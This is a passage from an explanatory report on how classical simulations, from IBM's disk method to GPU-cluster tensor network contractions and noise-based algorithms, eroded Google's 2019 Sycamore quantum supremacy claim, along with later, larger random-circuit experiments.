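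Aaronson replied that this did not undo the achievement under any definition he had ever used. He counted elementary operations instead of seconds and put the quantum chip's advantage at a factor of about 40 billion. He added that IBM's method would need 33 Summit supercomputers at 60 qubits and enough to fill a city at 70. He compared quantum supremacy to the eradication of measles, which can be achieved, temporarily lost and then achieved again. William Fefferman, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Nautilus that the time estimate was not very important, because what mattered was how the amount of classical computation needed grows with the number of qubits.

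Google's researchers were right about the physics, but their estimate of 10,000 years was probably too high by a factor of 1.4 million. They warned in their *Nature* paper that simulation would come to need less computation. The Conversation's *Google and IBM are at odds over quantum supremacy* quotes their prediction that better quantum hardware would consistently outpace these reductions.

### An upper bound presented as a measure of difficulty

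The 10,000 years was an upper bound on the classical time, so the 1.6 billion-fold speedup was also only an upper bound. Google announced both figures as if they described the task itself. An AI company that times its system against one untuned rival likewise gets only an upper bound on its speedup.

The supplement shows how easy it is to confuse the resources one program needs with the difficulty of the task. It describes its figures as "a lower bound on costs and simulation time" because jobs sharing a machine would slow each other down. That is correct for Google's program, which would probably have taken longer in practice. But a program's running time is only an upper bound on the time the task requires, since a faster program may exist. More careful timing would have improved the estimate for Google's program but would not have revealed IBM's alternative.

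To guarantee a speedup, Google would have needed to prove that every possible classical program, including those nobody has written, needs at least a certain number of steps. No such proof exists for circuits of a useful size. Proving that classical computers can't sample quantum circuits efficiently, without relying on unproven assumptions, would also prove that some problems solvable with modest memory can't be solved in modest time. Theorists had been trying to settle that question for decades when Google made its claim. Even this proof would only describe how the number of steps grows as circuits get larger, so it wouldn't set a minimum for 53 qubits.

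The supplement derives a lower bound on the number of steps a classical computer needs from two assumptions. The first is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that no method for solving the hardest logic puzzles does much better than trying every combination. The second is that the chip's errors amount to uniform noise. Under these assumptions, sampling some circuits on n qubits at fidelity F requires about F × 2^n steps. For Sycamore's 53 qubits and fidelity of 0.002, this is about 2 × 10^13 steps. Summit can perform about 1.5 × 10^17 operations per second, so it could complete that many steps in roughly a tenth of a millisecond.

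Even this bound favors Google, because the proof applies to specially constructed circuits rather than random ones and includes a correction term that disappears only for very large n. The shortest time that theory could support was more than fifteen orders of magnitude shorter than the time in the announcement, and the true time could have been anywhere between them.

Without a proof, the evidence that a task is hard is that capable people have tried to do it quickly and failed. That evidence is stronger the more people have tried and the longer they have spent. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, a review written largely at a company that develops tensor network methods, note that finding the best classical algorithm for a given quantum problem often remains an open research question. Outsiders had barely begun looking for faster classical methods for Sycamore's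 circuits when Google announced its result. IBM posted its method 37 days after the draft leaked, and *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) reports that a Chinese supercomputer did the sampling in 304 seconds.

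## How tensor networks brought the time down from years to seconds

The programs that eventually matched Sycamore used tensor network contraction instead of Google's hybrid method or IBM's disk-based one. Google had judged tensor network contraction impractical for its deeper circuits. Physicists originally developed the technique to study materials with strongly correlated particles, as Kshetrimayum and colleagues explain. Between 2020 and 2024, a few research groups made it fast enough to reach Sycamore's score in under a minute and a half.

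### A circuit as a network of small arrays

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A list has one index, and a table has two, for row and column. In a qubit circuit, each index takes the value 0 or 1, so a tensor with k indices holds 2^k numbers. A single-qubit gate is a table of four numbers, with one index for the input and one for the output. A two-qubit gate has two input indices and two output indices, so it holds 16 numbers.

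When one gate's output feeds into another gate, their arrays share an index. To contract the two arrays, a program multiplies their entries wherever the shared index has the same value, then adds the results for 0 and 1. This produces a single array without the shared index. For two tables, contraction is ordinary matrix multiplication. To find the amplitude of a particular bitstring, the program fixes the circuit's inputs at 0 and its outputs at the bits of the string, then contracts pairs of arrays until only one number, the amplitude, is left.

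This avoids storing all 2^53 amplitudes, but each full contraction gives the amplitude of just one string, and the task requires a million.

### Why the order changes the cost

Every order of contraction gives the same answer, but some orders take far more work than others. Contracting two arrays takes one multiplication for each combination of values of their indices, so a step with m different indices takes 2^m multiplications.

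Suppose six arrays form a ladder lying on its side, with A1, A2 and A3 along the top rail, B1, B2 and B3 along the bottom, and a rung joining each A to the B below it. Each link between arrays is an index they share. A program can contract each rail and then join the two, or it can contract the ladder from left to right.

| Step | Rail by rail | Multiplications | Left to right | Multiplications |
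|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 with A2 | 16 | A1 with B1 | 8 |
| 2 | Add A3 | 16 | Add A2 | 16 |
| 3 | B1 with B2 | 16 | Add B2 | 16 |
| 4 | Add B3 | 16 | Add A3 | 8 |
| 5 | Join the rails | 8 | Add B3 | 4 |
| Total | | 72 | | 52 |

With three rungs the difference is small. But a finished rail has a loose index for every rung, so its array doubles with each added rung. Working from left to right never leaves more than three loose indices, and each added rung takes only 32 more multiplications. For a ladder with 30 rungs, going rail by rail takes about 14 billion multiplications, while going from left to right takes 916.

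A Sycamore circuit simplifies to a network of about 400 arrays with no obvious direction in which to contract them, and there are far too many possible orders to try. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* reports that a good search found an order that needed about a millionth of the computation a poor order did. On a 100-qubit circuit laid out as a square grid, the same search reduced the computation only tenfold. The possible speedup therefore depends heavily on the circuit, and nobody can know it before searching.

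### Slicing

Even a good order can produce intermediate arrays that are too large for any computer's memory. Slicing avoids this by splitting the calculation into runs with smaller arrays. The program fixes one index at 0 and contracts the network, fixes it at 1 and contracts the network again, then adds the two results. The runs don't depend on each other, so separate processors can do them at the same time.

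Pan and Zhang (2021), in *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits*, had to handle an intermediate array with 2^53 entries, as many as the full state that IBM wanted to store on disk. Fixing 23 indices cut the array to 2^30 entries, or about 8.6 gigabytes, and divided the job into 8.4 million slices that each fitted on a single graphics processor (GPU).

Slicing adds arithmetic because every slice repeats any work that doesn't involve the fixed indices. It also restricts the choice of contraction order. More memory saves time because fewer slices are needed. In *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, the best plan for one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory had 2^30 slices, each taking 3.95 seconds. Pooling the memory of eight GPUs reduced this to 2^24 slices, each taking all eight GPUs 2.95 seconds. Total GPU time fell by a factor of 10.7.

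### 2020: better orders, but only estimates

*Hyper-optimized tensor network contraction* (Gray and Kourtis, 2020) describes software that searches for good contraction orders. One routine works from the bottom up, repeatedly choosing a pair of arrays that seems to need little computation to contract, with some randomness so that each attempt gives a different order. Another works from the top down, splitting the network where few indices cross the split, then splitting each part again until the pieces are tiny. Over many attempts, an optimiser adjusts the software's settings based on which orders have needed the least computation.

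Gray and Kourtis estimated that this made Sycamore's hardest circuits more than 10,000 times faster to simulate than Google had expected, which would cut the time from 10,000 years to less than one, but they didn't run the simulation. Their software also worked on problems unrelated to quantum chips. It solved 99 of 100 problems from a 2020 contest in counting the solutions to logical formulas, where the best score had been 69. Progress in fields unrelated to quantum computing could therefore undermine Google's estimate.

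Three months later, in *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Alibaba noticed that nearly all the computation in a contraction occurs along one path, which they called the stem. Along the stem, a single large array absorbs small ones one after another. They concentrated on this path, trying every possible order for short stretches of it and slicing the indices that persist along most of it.

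To turn amplitudes into samples, they also left six of the 53 output qubits open, which gives the amplitudes of 64 strings for little more computation than one string needs. The program can almost always accept one of the 64 as a sample from the circuit's output distribution. Huang and colleagues estimated that a cluster comparable to Summit would need 833 seconds for each near-perfect sample. Sycamore's fidelity was 0.002, so 2,000 perfect strings mixed with 998,000 random ones would match the fidelity of its million samples. Generating those 2,000 strings would take 19.3 days.

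This estimate is longer than IBM's 2.55 days but rests on firmer evidence. The job consists of 2^25 slices that have the same structure and can run independently, so timing some of them gives a good estimate for the rest. Huang and colleagues objected that IBM's assumptions were optimistic and hard to judge without tests on real hardware. Still, they computed complete samples only for circuits of 12 and 14 cycles. At 14 cycles, they estimated that a job Google had expected to take 1.1 years would take 264 seconds, about half the time Sycamore had needed. For the 20-cycle circuits in the headline claim, they had only an extrapolation.

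### 2021: more strings from each contraction

In March 2021, Pan and Zhang calculated the probabilities of two million strings from a 20-cycle circuit, which they said nobody had previously done for even one string.

Their method splits the network into a large "head" of 345 arrays and a small "tail" of 36. Of the 53 output bits, they fixed the 32 in the head at 0 and let the 21 in the tail vary. The head accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the work. Its result is the same for every string that begins with those 32 zeros, so the program contracts the head once and reuses the result for all 2^21 possible endings. The job took five days on 60 GPUs that the team shared with other users.

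The calculation was impressive, but it did not match what Sycamore had done. The chip's strings were independent of each other, while Pan and Zhang's all had 32 bits in common. As a group, these strings scored about 0, no better than random guesses. Pan and Zhang then kept the more likely half, which raised the score to 0.739. They pointed out the correlation and said that mixing the 220 most likely strings with 999,780 random ones would hide it. The resulting million strings would match Sycamore's score of 0.002 with almost no correlation.

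The 304-second simulation of autumn 2021 had the same limitation. The team ran it on a new Sunway supercomputer, using about 42 million processor cores and storing numbers in half precision to reduce memory use. As in Pan and Zhang's calculation, the run produced one batch of 2^21 strings that shared 32 bits. If each batch supplies one independent sample, the full task needs 2,000 batches, which would take seven days. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* presents the 304 seconds as a strict comparison with Sycamore's 200 seconds, though the team acknowledged in an appendix that finding the fairest comparison was not its main focus.

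The team argued that seven days was too pessimistic because newer methods could reuse work between unrelated strings. Pan, Chen and Zhang soon confirmed this with one of those methods. In *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* (November 2021), they produced about a million independent strings from a single contraction.

They first broke eight of the network's links, removing four two-qubit gates. This made the network easier to contract but the result less accurate. Breaking a link means keeping only the part of the sum where its index is 0. Each break halves the fidelity, so eight breaks reduce it to 1/256, or 0.0039. That would be too low for most calculations, but Sycamore's own fidelity was lower.

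Google had chosen its two-qubit gate because it was hard to simulate, but Pan and colleagues also found that this choice helped their method. Slicing fixes one of the gate's indices, and the rest of the gate then nearly separates into two pieces, so the program can break a further link there with little loss of fidelity. Doing this at 21 gates lowered the fidelity by only about 4 per cent, to 0.0037.

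Finally, the program calculated amplitudes for 2^20 groups of 64 strings. The strings in a group shared 47 randomly chosen bits and differed in the other six. The program drew one string from each group using the calculated probabilities. The whole job took about 15 hours on 512 GPUs. As far as Pan and colleagues knew, nobody had done the 20-cycle sampling task on a classical machine before.

It was also still 270 times slower than the chip. They estimated that an exascale supercomputer, one capable of 10^18 operations per second, could finish in a few dozen seconds if the program ran at high efficiency. Their own program had used only about 19 per cent of its GPUs' capacity.

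The work needed for a single contraction hardly changed over these 18 months. Huang and colleagues needed 6.7 × 10^18 multiplications for one near-perfect sample. Pan and Zhang needed 4.5 × 10^18 for two million related strings, and Pan, Chen and Zhang needed 3.5 × 10^18 for a million independent ones. For the whole task, however, the 2020 method would have required 2,000 contractions, so the total work fell by a factor of nearly 4,000, mostly because each contraction now produced many samples instead of one.

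### 2024: faster than the chip

Xian-He Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*. Several of them work at USTC, which also builds quantum chips. They took three million groups of 1,024 strings, calculated a rough probability for each string, and kept the three million strings with the highest values. This post-selection raised the score by a factor of about seven, the natural logarithm of 1,024.

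Each slice contributes equally to the fidelity, so the program needed only 0.03 per cent of the 2^24 slices, or about 5,000, to reach Sycamore's score. It finished in 86.4 seconds on 1,432 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, while Sycamore takes 600 seconds to produce three million strings.

The program's sevenfold lead over the chip is about the same size as the gain from post-selection. Without post-selection, the program would have to contract about seven times as many slices, and the same cluster would need roughly ten minutes, about as long as the chip took. Anyone who rejects post-selection therefore has reason to call the result a tie. But a tie does little to support the 2019 claim, because the running time falls in proportion to the number of GPUs, and a cluster twice as large would beat the chip without post-selection.

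The team checked its fidelity against exact amplitudes from an earlier study and measured 0.018 per cent, close to the 0.019 per cent it had predicted. Multiplying the measured fidelity by seven gives a score of about 0.0013, lower than the paper's figure of 0.002. The check may have used fewer slices than the full run. If it didn't, reaching 0.002 would take about 60 per cent more time, and the cluster would still finish in under two and a half minutes.

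The claim about energy is weaker. The team wrote that it had refuted Google on energy use as well as time, but the cluster used 13.7 kilowatt-hours, about three times the 4.3 that Sycamore used for cooling water. Earlier simulations had used about a thousand times as much energy as Sycamore. A few days later, The Quantum Insider's *Supremacy Surprise* (2024) reported that researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had beaten Sycamore on both time and energy with more than 2,300 A100s.

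### The falling ratio

This table divides each classical time by Sycamore's time for the same number of strings.

| Date | Simulation | Classical time | Basis | Ratio | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Google's hybrid method | 10,000 years | Estimate | 1.6 billion | Faster methods existed |
| October 2019 | IBM's disk method | 2.55 days | Estimate | 1,100 | Nobody ran it |
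| February 2020 | Gray and Kourtis | Under a year | Estimate | Under 160,000 | Nobody ran it |
| May 2020 | Huang and colleagues | 19.3 days | Timed slices, scaled up | 8,300 | Full samples only up to 14 cycles |
| March 2021 | Pan and Zhang | 5 days | Full run | 2,200 | Correlated, post-selected strings |
| Autumn 2021 | *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* | 304 seconds | Full run | 1.5 | One correlated batch; about 3,000 for the whole task |
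| November 2021 | Pan and colleagues | 15 hours | Full run | 270 | Still slower than the chip |
| June 2024 | *Leapfrogging Sycamore* | 86.4 seconds | Full run | 0.14 | Post-selected strings; about 1 without |

The ratio moves up and down because the rows don't all measure the same thing. The 1.5 from autumn 2021 is the most misleading entry because it compares the whole task on the chip with a small part of it on the supercomputer. Only two entries cover full runs with independent strings: 270 after 25 months and 0.14 after 56 months.

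Most of the reduction in classical computing time came from IBM's estimate, before anyone had run the simulation. That estimate still left classical computers about 1,100 times slower than the quantum processor. The full run in November 2021 was four times faster than IBM had predicted, but closing the whole gap took almost five years.

### How much came from better algorithms

A shorter running time can come from a better method or a bigger machine, so GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran, give a fairer comparison. The run of November 2021 used 512 GPUs for 15 hours, or about 7,700 GPU-hours. The run of June 2024 used 1,432 GPUs for 86.4 seconds, or about 34 GPU-hours. The running time fell by a factor of 625, of which the larger number of GPUs explains a factor of only 2.8 and the fall in GPU-hours the remaining factor of about 220.

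Part of the factor of 220 came from faster hardware and a lower target rather than algorithmic progress. The 2021 run used Nvidia V100s, while the 2024 run used newer A100s, which were about twice as fast when Pan and Zhang timed the same slice on both. The 2024 run also had a lower target, a score of 0.002 instead of a fidelity of 0.0037, which nearly halved the work. Post-selection contributed a factor of about seven, and pooling the memory of eight GPUs contributed a factor of 10.7.

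These four factors multiply to about 270, close enough to 220 to suggest that they explain most of the change. The match is only rough, because the teams measured the factors on different programs. Pooling memory was the largest factor, and it was also partly a hardware gain, since it relies on fast connections between the GPUs in each machine. Without post-selection, the 2024 run would have needed about 240 GPU-hours, still about 30 times fewer than in 2021.

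By the same measure, Sycamore was about as fast at this one task as a mid-sized GPU cluster. It matched about 206 A100s using post-selection, according to *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, and about 1,400 without it.

### The score of 0.549

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Sycamore Simulation*, a later article, reports a simulation of a 53-qubit Sycamore circuit with a speedup of more than 69 million. Its XEB score was 0.549, hundreds of times higher than Sycamore's 0.002. The article is based on *Revisiting Quantum Supremacy* (December 2025), by Bob Wold and Venkateswaran Kasirajan of the company Quantum Rings. Their program builds the circuit's quantum state on a single A100 and saves it to shared storage, and ordinary processors then draw the strings from it. A full list of 2^53 amplitudes does not fit on one GPU, so the program must store the state in compressed or approximate form.

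The score of 0.549 and the speedup seem to belong to different circuits. Quantum Zeitgeist gives the score for "a 53-qubit circuit" and then describes the 20-cycle run, which took just over an hour with 100 processor jobs, as the simulation of "a more complex circuit". It gives no separate score for that run. If 0.549 comes from a shallower circuit, it should be compared with Sycamore's much higher score on that circuit, not with 0.002. An hour on one A100 would be a large improvement on 34 GPU-hours, but only if the 20-cycle strings scored at least 0.002.

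The 69-million-fold speedup is relative to Google's estimate of 10,000 years, so the new simulation takes about 76 minutes. That is more than 20 times slower than Sycamore and about 50 times slower than the 2024 cluster, though on far less hardware.

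## How errors in the quantum chip help the classical rival

Sycamore averaged between six and seven errors per run of a 20-cycle circuit: about 1.8 in its single-qubit gates, 2.7 in its two-qubit gates and 2.0 in its readouts. If errors occur independently, about one run in 670 has none, which is the fidelity of 0.0015 that Google's formula predicts. *Statistical Aspects of the Quantum Supremacy Demonstration* (2020) reports that Google found the formula matched the measured fidelity to within 10 to 20 per cent in a large number of experiments. A single error makes a sample useless, so a classical rival only has to match a machine that produces a usable sample about once in 500 runs.

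Because the errors multiply, fidelity depends strongly on hardware quality. Halving every error rate would raise it from 0.0015 to about 0.039, and a rival that adds up a matching share of the circuit's paths would have to do 26 times as much work. At the original error rates, running 40 cycles instead of 20 would cut the fidelity by a factor of about 86. Detecting the weaker signal would take about 7,000 times as many strings, extending the 200-second run to 17 days. *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (2016), from the Google-led team, used a similar estimate to forecast a fidelity of at least 0.1 on a grid of 49 qubits.

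In the simulations described so far, the classical rival's work was proportional to the fidelity it reached, so a five-hundredth of the fidelity took a five-hundredth of the work. Other methods exploit the chip's errors to save much more work than that.

### Keeping only the strongest correlations

In *What limits the simulation of quantum computers?*, Zhou, Stoudenmire and Waintal (2020) argued that a noisy chip builds up far less usable entanglement than a perfect one, so a simulator can store the noisy chip's state in compressed form.

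We can see how the compression works by dividing the qubits into a left half and a right half. Any state of the whole chip is a weighted sum of terms, each pairing one state of the left half with one state of the right. Unentangled halves need a single term, while fully entangled halves of 27 qubits each need 2^27, or about 134 million. The program keeps the terms with the largest weights, up to a fixed number called the bond dimension, and discards the rest. The squared weights of all the terms add up to 1, and if those of the kept terms add up to 0.99, that step has a fidelity of 0.99.

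A matrix product state makes such divisions at many places at once. It stores the chip's state as a chain of tensors, each sharing an index with its neighbours, and the bond dimension limits how many values that index can take. The program applies gates inside one tensor exactly. A gate between neighbouring tensors increases the number of terms, which the program then trims back to the limit. The losses from trimming compound from gate to gate, just as a chip's errors do, so the program has an error rate per gate that can be compared with a chip's.

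For a fixed bond dimension, the running time grows only in proportion to the number of qubits and the depth. Zhou and colleagues simulated a line of 60 qubits through 200 layers on a laptop, with a fidelity of about 99 per cent per gate. Raising the bond dimension reduced the error per gate to about 1 per cent, but reducing it further took exponentially more work.

They then simulated a 54-qubit grid very similar to Sycamore's, with 20 layers of gates. They grouped the grid's 12 columns into four tensors and kept 320 terms at each division. The simulation took under 48 hours on one processor core, used 4.5 gigabytes of memory, and reached an overall fidelity slightly above 0.002.

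These circuits were easier than Google's, so the result does not refute Google's claim. They used a standard two-qubit gate that splits into two terms, while Google's splits into four and generally creates entanglement faster. With a gate close to Google's, the fidelity per gate fell to 92 per cent, and a better grouping of the qubits raised it only to 95 per cent, compared with 98.6 per cent for Sycamore. Over 430 gates, 95 per cent compounds to 3 × 10^(−10), which is millions of times too low to match Sycamore. Zhou and colleagues expected that a few hundred cores and a few terabytes of memory would close the gap, but they did not try it.

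LaRose adds that researchers don't generally count this work as a refutation partly because it defined fidelity differently. Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap between their compressed state and the perfect one, while Google measured an XEB score. This difference probably favours the simulation, because a compressed state can have an XEB score higher than its overlap.

Ayral, Louvet and colleagues relied on that effect in *A density-matrix renormalization group algorithm for simulating quantum circuits* (2022). They simulated essentially Google's gate sequence and compressed the state after several layers at a time, which loses less than compressing it after every gate. Their fidelity was 97.5 per cent per gate. In their simulations the score was roughly the square root of the overall fidelity, which made it higher than Sycamore's score.

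| Machine or program | Two-qubit gate | Fidelity per gate | Fidelity after 430 gates | XEB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore | Google's | 98.6% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Standard | 98.6% | 0.002 | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | Close to Google's | 95% | 3 × 10^(−10) | Not reported |
| Ayral and colleagues | Google's | 97.5% | 0.00002 | about 0.004 |

Ayral and colleagues needed only one core to match the quality of Sycamore's strings, but this does not mean they could produce a million of them in 200 seconds. Their most accurate mode calculates the amplitude of one chosen string at a time. The square-root rule is also open to question. Google's *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* derives a different rule for a deep circuit compressed into two tensors, in which the score is about equal to the fidelity. If that rule applied here, the program's score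 would be about a hundred times too low. Ayral and colleagues support their rule with calculations and simulations but warn that it does not always hold.

Their comparison of different circuits is stronger evidence against the idea that Sycamore's result measures general computing power. They replaced the random circuit with one designed for an optimization problem, keeping the same number of qubits and two-qubit gates. The program's error per gate fell from 8 per cent, in its simpler mode, to 0.07 per cent, which gives a fidelity of about 0.74 over 430 gates. Sycamore achieved a fidelity of 0.002 on the random circuit, and they expected a real chip to do worse than that on the optimization circuit. Random circuits are therefore close to the best case for the chip and the worst case for this kind of program.

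Compression also has limits. Google estimated that matching a fidelity of even 0.0001 on its 70-qubit, 24-cycle circuits would require a bond dimension of about ten million. The two tensors would hold almost 10^18 numbers, far more than the largest supercomputer could store in memory.

### Adding up Pauli paths

In *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy random circuit sampling*, Aharonov, Gao and colleagues (2022) proved that noise gives a classical simulator an advantage. Instead of using amplitudes, their algorithm describes the chip's state as a weighted sum of strings of letters. Each string labels every qubit I, X, Y or Z, where I (the identity) carries no information about the qubit and the other three describe its state along three axes. A chip with n qubits has 4^n such strings.

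Each layer of gates turns one assignment into a mixture of others. A Pauli path is a choice of one assignment for each stage of the circuit, from the starting state to the measurement. The contributions of all the paths add up to the exact probability of an output string. For a perfect chip, there are far too many paths to add up, but noise makes most of them negligible.

Suppose that at every layer each qubit has a small probability γ of having its state replaced by a random one. This noise leaves the letter I unchanged and multiplies the weight of X, Y or Z by 1 − γ, so it multiplies the contribution of a path with w letters other than I by (1 − γ)^w. If γ is 1 per cent, a path with 100 such letters keeps 37 per cent of its contribution. A path with 800, roughly typical for 53 qubits and 20 layers, keeps 0.03 per cent. The program drops every path with more than a chosen number of these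 letters.

In random circuits, the contributions of the dropped paths are uncorrelated on average, so they largely cancel instead of adding up to a large error. The remaining paths are also easier to list than they seem, because a gate acting on two I's always produces two I's, which rules out most sequences of letters. Gao and Duan's earlier method, from 2018, did not use this shortcut and needed more than polynomial time.

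The theorem's algorithm produces strings that no statistical test can reliably tell from the noisy chip's, whereas the spoofing programs described earlier are designed only to get a high XEB score. The algorithm's running time is at most polynomial in the time the experiment takes. So if the error rate per gate stays constant as chips grow, quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than classical ones at random circuit sampling without error correction.

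The proof assumes that the output is spread over many strings (anti-concentration), which requires the circuit's depth to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of qubits. It also assumes a simple form of noise and sufficiently random gates. Aharonov and colleagues could verify the randomness condition only for gates closely related to those in the real experiments. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Algorithm Closes Quantum Supremacy Window*, a circuit with very few layers creates too little entanglement to be hard to simulate, while in a circuit with many layers, errors destroy the entanglement. Before 2022, a lasting advantage still seemed possible at depths in between. For the shallower circuits that the theorem doesn't cover, the computer scientist Bill Fefferman gave a lasting advantage "pretty small odds".

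None of this helps anyone simulate Sycamore. The exponent in the running time is of order 1/γ, or about 100 for an error rate of 1 per cent. If it were exactly 100, simulating 53 qubits would take 53^100 steps, or about 10^172, while a list of all the chip's amplitudes has only about 10^16 entries. With n qubits, n^100 stays above 2^n until n reaches about 1,000, where both are around 10^300. Hardware with a lower error rate makes the exponent larger. Aharonov and colleagues say that their algorithm is not practical and does not address experiments of a fixed size. Aaronson called it "a beautiful theoretical result", and Sergio Boixo, who leads Google's work on quantum supremacy, told Quanta Magazine he saw it mainly as a confirmation of random circuit sampling.

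### How clean a chip has to be

Google's researchers measured how much noise a chip can tolerate before an approximation that takes little computation can match it. Besides the noise threshold described earlier, *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* also reports a sharp change in behaviour that depends on the circuit's depth.

A perfect n-qubit chip that runs no cycles always returns all zeros and scores 2^n − 1, so larger chips score higher on very shallow circuits. They score lower on deep circuits because they make more errors. When the team plotted the score against depth for chips of several sizes, the curves crossed at a single depth. The score tracks fidelity only beyond that depth, where the output is spread widely enough.

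The noise threshold varies between circuits. In the earlier model of two halves joined by one gate every T cycles, the score stops tracking fidelity above about 4 ln 2 / T errors per cycle. That is 0.35 for a gate every 8 cycles, 0.23 for every 12 and 0.15 for every 18. The team injected noise into all three arrangements and also found that the more slowly entanglement spreads between the halves, the lower the chip's error rate has to be. In two-dimensional grids, where most entanglement spreads through the interior of each half, the threshold was between 0.5 and 0.6 and barely depended on the number of joining gates.

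A classical program can outscore the chip even when the score correctly measures the chip's fidelity. The supplement describes a program that takes little compute and leaves out the joining gates. In the two-halves model, it outscores the chip above 2 ln 2 / T errors per cycle, which is half the error rate at which the score stops being valid. With a joining gate every 12 cycles (T = 12), the score is valid but the program still beats the chip between 0.12 and 0.23 errors per cycle.

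On a chip with fewer errors, these shortcuts fail and a rival has to simulate the whole circuit, which is sometimes feasible. The 2019 Sycamore circuits had about 0.22 errors per cycle, well under Google's cautious threshold of 0.47 for grids, but the GPU cluster of 2024 beat the chip anyway. An experimenter can use the threshold to judge which kind of attack to worry about, but not how long the attack will take.

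It also fits the 2022 theorem. At a constant error rate per gate, the number of errors per cycle rises with the number of qubits. Google's 67-qubit chip had about 0.15 errors per cycle, and a chip with the same gates would reach the threshold of 0.47 at roughly 210 qubits. To stay below it, engineers would have to halve the error rate per gate each time the number of qubits doubled, which probably can't continue for long without error correction.

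Making the circuit deeper does not help the chip either. Google found that its estimate of the classical work grows exponentially with the number of cycles only up to a depth proportional to the square root of the number of qubits. Beyond that depth, the estimate grows linearly, while the chip's fidelity keeps falling exponentially. Each extra cycle then lowers the fidelity by a larger factor than it raises the classical work. With 67 or 70 qubits, 24 cycles are enough to reach that depth.

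### Noisy circuits since 2024

Later work has extended the theory to more realistic noise and to shallower circuits. Besides becoming random, real qubits decay towards their lowest-energy state. *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy quantum circuits* (2024) considers a version of this decay with a random direction. For most starting states, average measurements then depend only on the last layers of the circuit. The number of layers that matter is of order (1/γ) × log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. With both γ and ε at 1 per cent, that is several hundred layers, so a simulator could skip most of a circuit with 10,000 layers but would save no work on one with 20.

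Two papers from October 2025 address the shallow circuits that Aharonov and colleagues had to exclude. Lee, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Classical simulation of noisy random circuits from exponential decay of correlation*, start from a different property: once the bits surrounding a given bit are known, the extra information that other bits give about it shrinks exponentially with distance. They proved that when a circuit has this property, a classical program can sample from a line of qubits in polynomial time and from a grid in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent grows slowly with the number of qubits. Their evidence that noisy random circuits generally have this property comes from simulations.

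*Classically Sampling Noisy Quantum Circuits in Quasi-Polynomial Time under Approximate Markovianity* (2025) proves a similar property for every circuit whose noise exceeds a fixed threshold. For random circuits with any constant noise rate, including shallow ones, it offers strong analytical and numerical evidence but not a full proof. Fefferman's odds therefore look about right, but according to *Complex Quantum Dynamics Versus Classical Simulability of Noisy Random Circuits* (September 2026), nobody has yet shown in general whether the shallow noisy circuits on present hardware are hard to simulate or can be simulated efficiently.

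Experimenters would benefit from a test that tells them in advance whether a particular circuit has a classical shortcut. *The unbearable hardness of deciding about magic* (2026) examines one family of shortcuts, those that extend the efficient simulation of Clifford gates, and finds that deciding whether they apply to a noisy circuit is significantly harder than simulating the circuit by brute force.

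Theorems about growth rates are therefore good evidence about the long-term trend but poor evidence about any particular machine. The tensor network programs that caught up with Sycamore take exponential time, and Aharonov and colleagues expected a few extra qubits to make them impractical. The polynomial-time program would never finish, so ranking the two by growth rate in 2022 would have favored the wrong one. The theorem is a strong reason to doubt that chips without error correction can keep a growing lead at random circuit sampling for decades. But whether a specific headline speedup survives the next two years depends on constants and exponents that the theorem leaves open, and the best guide to those is the fastest program anyone has run.

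## Larger random circuits and which claims still stand

By the time a GPU cluster overtook Sycamore in June 2024, quantum teams had already run harder circuits than Sycamore's from 2019. Between 2021 and December 2026, they ran at least nine larger experiments. Classical methods have roughly caught up with the two from 2021, at least in theory. No published classical run appears to match any of the other seven.

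USTC ran both of the 2021 experiments. Its Zuchongzhi 2.0 chip sampled a 56-qubit circuit with 20 cycles in about 1.2 hours. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) estimates that the most powerful supercomputer would need at least eight years for the same task. According to LaRose, Zuchongzhi 2.1 then ran 60 qubits for 24 cycles in about 4.2 hours, a task estimated to take 48,000 years on a classical computer.

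USTC has since lowered these estimates itself. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage*, recalculated them for Frontier, a newer supercomputer at Oak Ridge. Frontier would need 5.3 seconds to produce a million strings from the 56-qubit circuit. For the 60-qubit circuit, their operation count implies about six minutes, or 55 seconds if Frontier could use its disks as memory. A chip as fast as Sycamore takes 200 seconds per million strings. By these estimates, the 56-qubit claim no longer holds and the 60-qubit one is close to a tie, though nobody seems to have run either simulation.

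### Seven newer experiments

In 2023 Google ran two larger circuits on improved Sycamore chips, one with 67 qubits and 32 cycles and the other with 70 qubits and 24 cycles. The 67-qubit circuit had 880 two-qubit gates, twice as many as the 2019 circuit, but its fidelity was only about 50% lower.

Quantinuum builds its computers from trapped ions, which it moves around so that any two can interact. Its H2 machine, described in *The computational power of random quantum circuits in arbitrary geometries* (2024), ran 20-layer circuits on 56 qubits with a fidelity of about 0.17, about 80 times Sycamore's. But moving ions is slow. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) puts each layer at 80 milliseconds, compared with 20 nanoseconds for Google's chips. Producing one string therefore takes at least 1.6 seconds, and a million would take more than 18 days. *Helios* (Ransford, Allman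 and colleagues, 2025) describes the next machine, which has 98 qubits, makes about eight errors per 10,000 two-qubit gates and takes 55 milliseconds per layer.

Google announced in December 2024 that Willow, its 105-qubit chip, had completed a sampling task in under five minutes that would take a leading supercomputer 10^25 years. Three months later, Physics World's *Quantum computers extend lead over classical machines in random circuit sampling* (2025) reported that Google had published no peer-reviewed research on this use of Willow. This makes the 10^25-year estimate, the largest in the field, one of the hardest to examine. USTC's 83-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.0 followed within days of Google's announcement, with a full paper.

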